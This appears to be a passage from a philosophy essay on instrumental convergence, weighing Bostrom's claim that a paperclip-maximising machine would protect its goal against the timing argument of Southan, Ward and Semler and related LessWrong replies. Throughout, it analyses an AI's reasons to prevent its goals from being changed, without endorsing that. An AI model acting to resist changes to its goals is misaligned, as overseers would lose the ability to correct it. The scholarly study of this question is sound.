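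Even then, besides having a good argument for Smith's theory, the designers would have to make the machine able to recognise the reason and get it to care. Suppose they built it to count self-governance as worth 50 units of paperclips. It would choose B, but an instrumentalist could explain this as easily as a constitutivist could, because the machine would have two final ends.

### Must it keep its goal?

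Bostrom thinks the machine would usually want to protect its goal. If it still wants paperclips next year, it will go on making them, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone from changing what it wants. He allows exceptions. For example, it might adopt the further final goal of keeping its agreements, so that others would trust it enough to trade. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires, and also finds that instrumental rationality gives them some bias towards keeping those desires.

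Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. It requires agents to take suitable means to the ends they have, and choosing ends for good reasons is a different kind of rationality. In one example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. On Monday there is no cake to eat, and by Tuesday eating it is no longer her goal, so she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

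In the LessWrong discussion *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan agrees that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it, and claims only that abandoning the goal isn't instrumentally irrational. One critic replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button, and she doesn't press it. The critic says Marian goes wrong on the first day, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is passing up something she knows is necessary for it.

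Southan and colleagues anticipated an objection of this kind. They reply that Marian fails to paint the wall only after she has lost the goal, so she hasn't failed to achieve a goal of hers. But as the critic points out, means-end irrationality is a matter of not taking the necessary means, and an agent can be guilty of that before she has failed at anything. The reply also seems to excuse too much, since a machine that let someone destroy it would have no goals afterwards either and would be equally blameless.

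Ronya's and Marian's cases may need different answers. On the wide-scope view of means-end coherence, an agent can comply by giving up the end, so Ronya is never incoherent if she drops her goal outright. But Marian keeps her goal throughout the first day without intending what she knows it requires. Southan and colleagues therefore seem right about goals that an agent gives up, but wrong about goals that an agent still has and knowingly allows to lapse.

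Even Ronya may not be entirely rational. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A man who means to write a novel might have a good reason to put it off each day, yet still be irrational over ten years in which he writes nothing. If Tenenbaum is right, showing that Ronya is rational at each moment doesn't show that she is rational over the whole period. However, the man keeps his goal for all ten years, whereas Ronya gives hers up before anyone offers her cake.

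Another participant in the LessWrong discussion distinguishes two kinds of agent by what they maximise:

- Σ V₀(sₜ): the agent adds up the value of the world's state *s* at every future time *t*, judged by the values it has now.
- Σ Vₜ(sₜ): the agent judges each future state by the values it will have at that time.

An agent that wants the future to go a certain way has a strong reason to protect its present values. An agent that wants to satisfy whatever values it has would rather give itself values that are very easy to satisfy, if it could. Bostrom's machine is of the first kind, because it wants there to be as many paperclips as possible over the whole future. So its reason to protect its goal depends on the content of that goal as well as on means-end rationality.

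A constitutivist could still find some support in the argument about timing. If the machine could drop its goal without making an instrumental mistake, then it could start caring about self-governance instead without violating means-end rationality. But Southan says that the argument isn't a prediction about what an agent will do, and nothing the machine wants would normally lead it to drop the goal. While choosing between A and B, it still wants only paperclips, and A yields ten more units of them.
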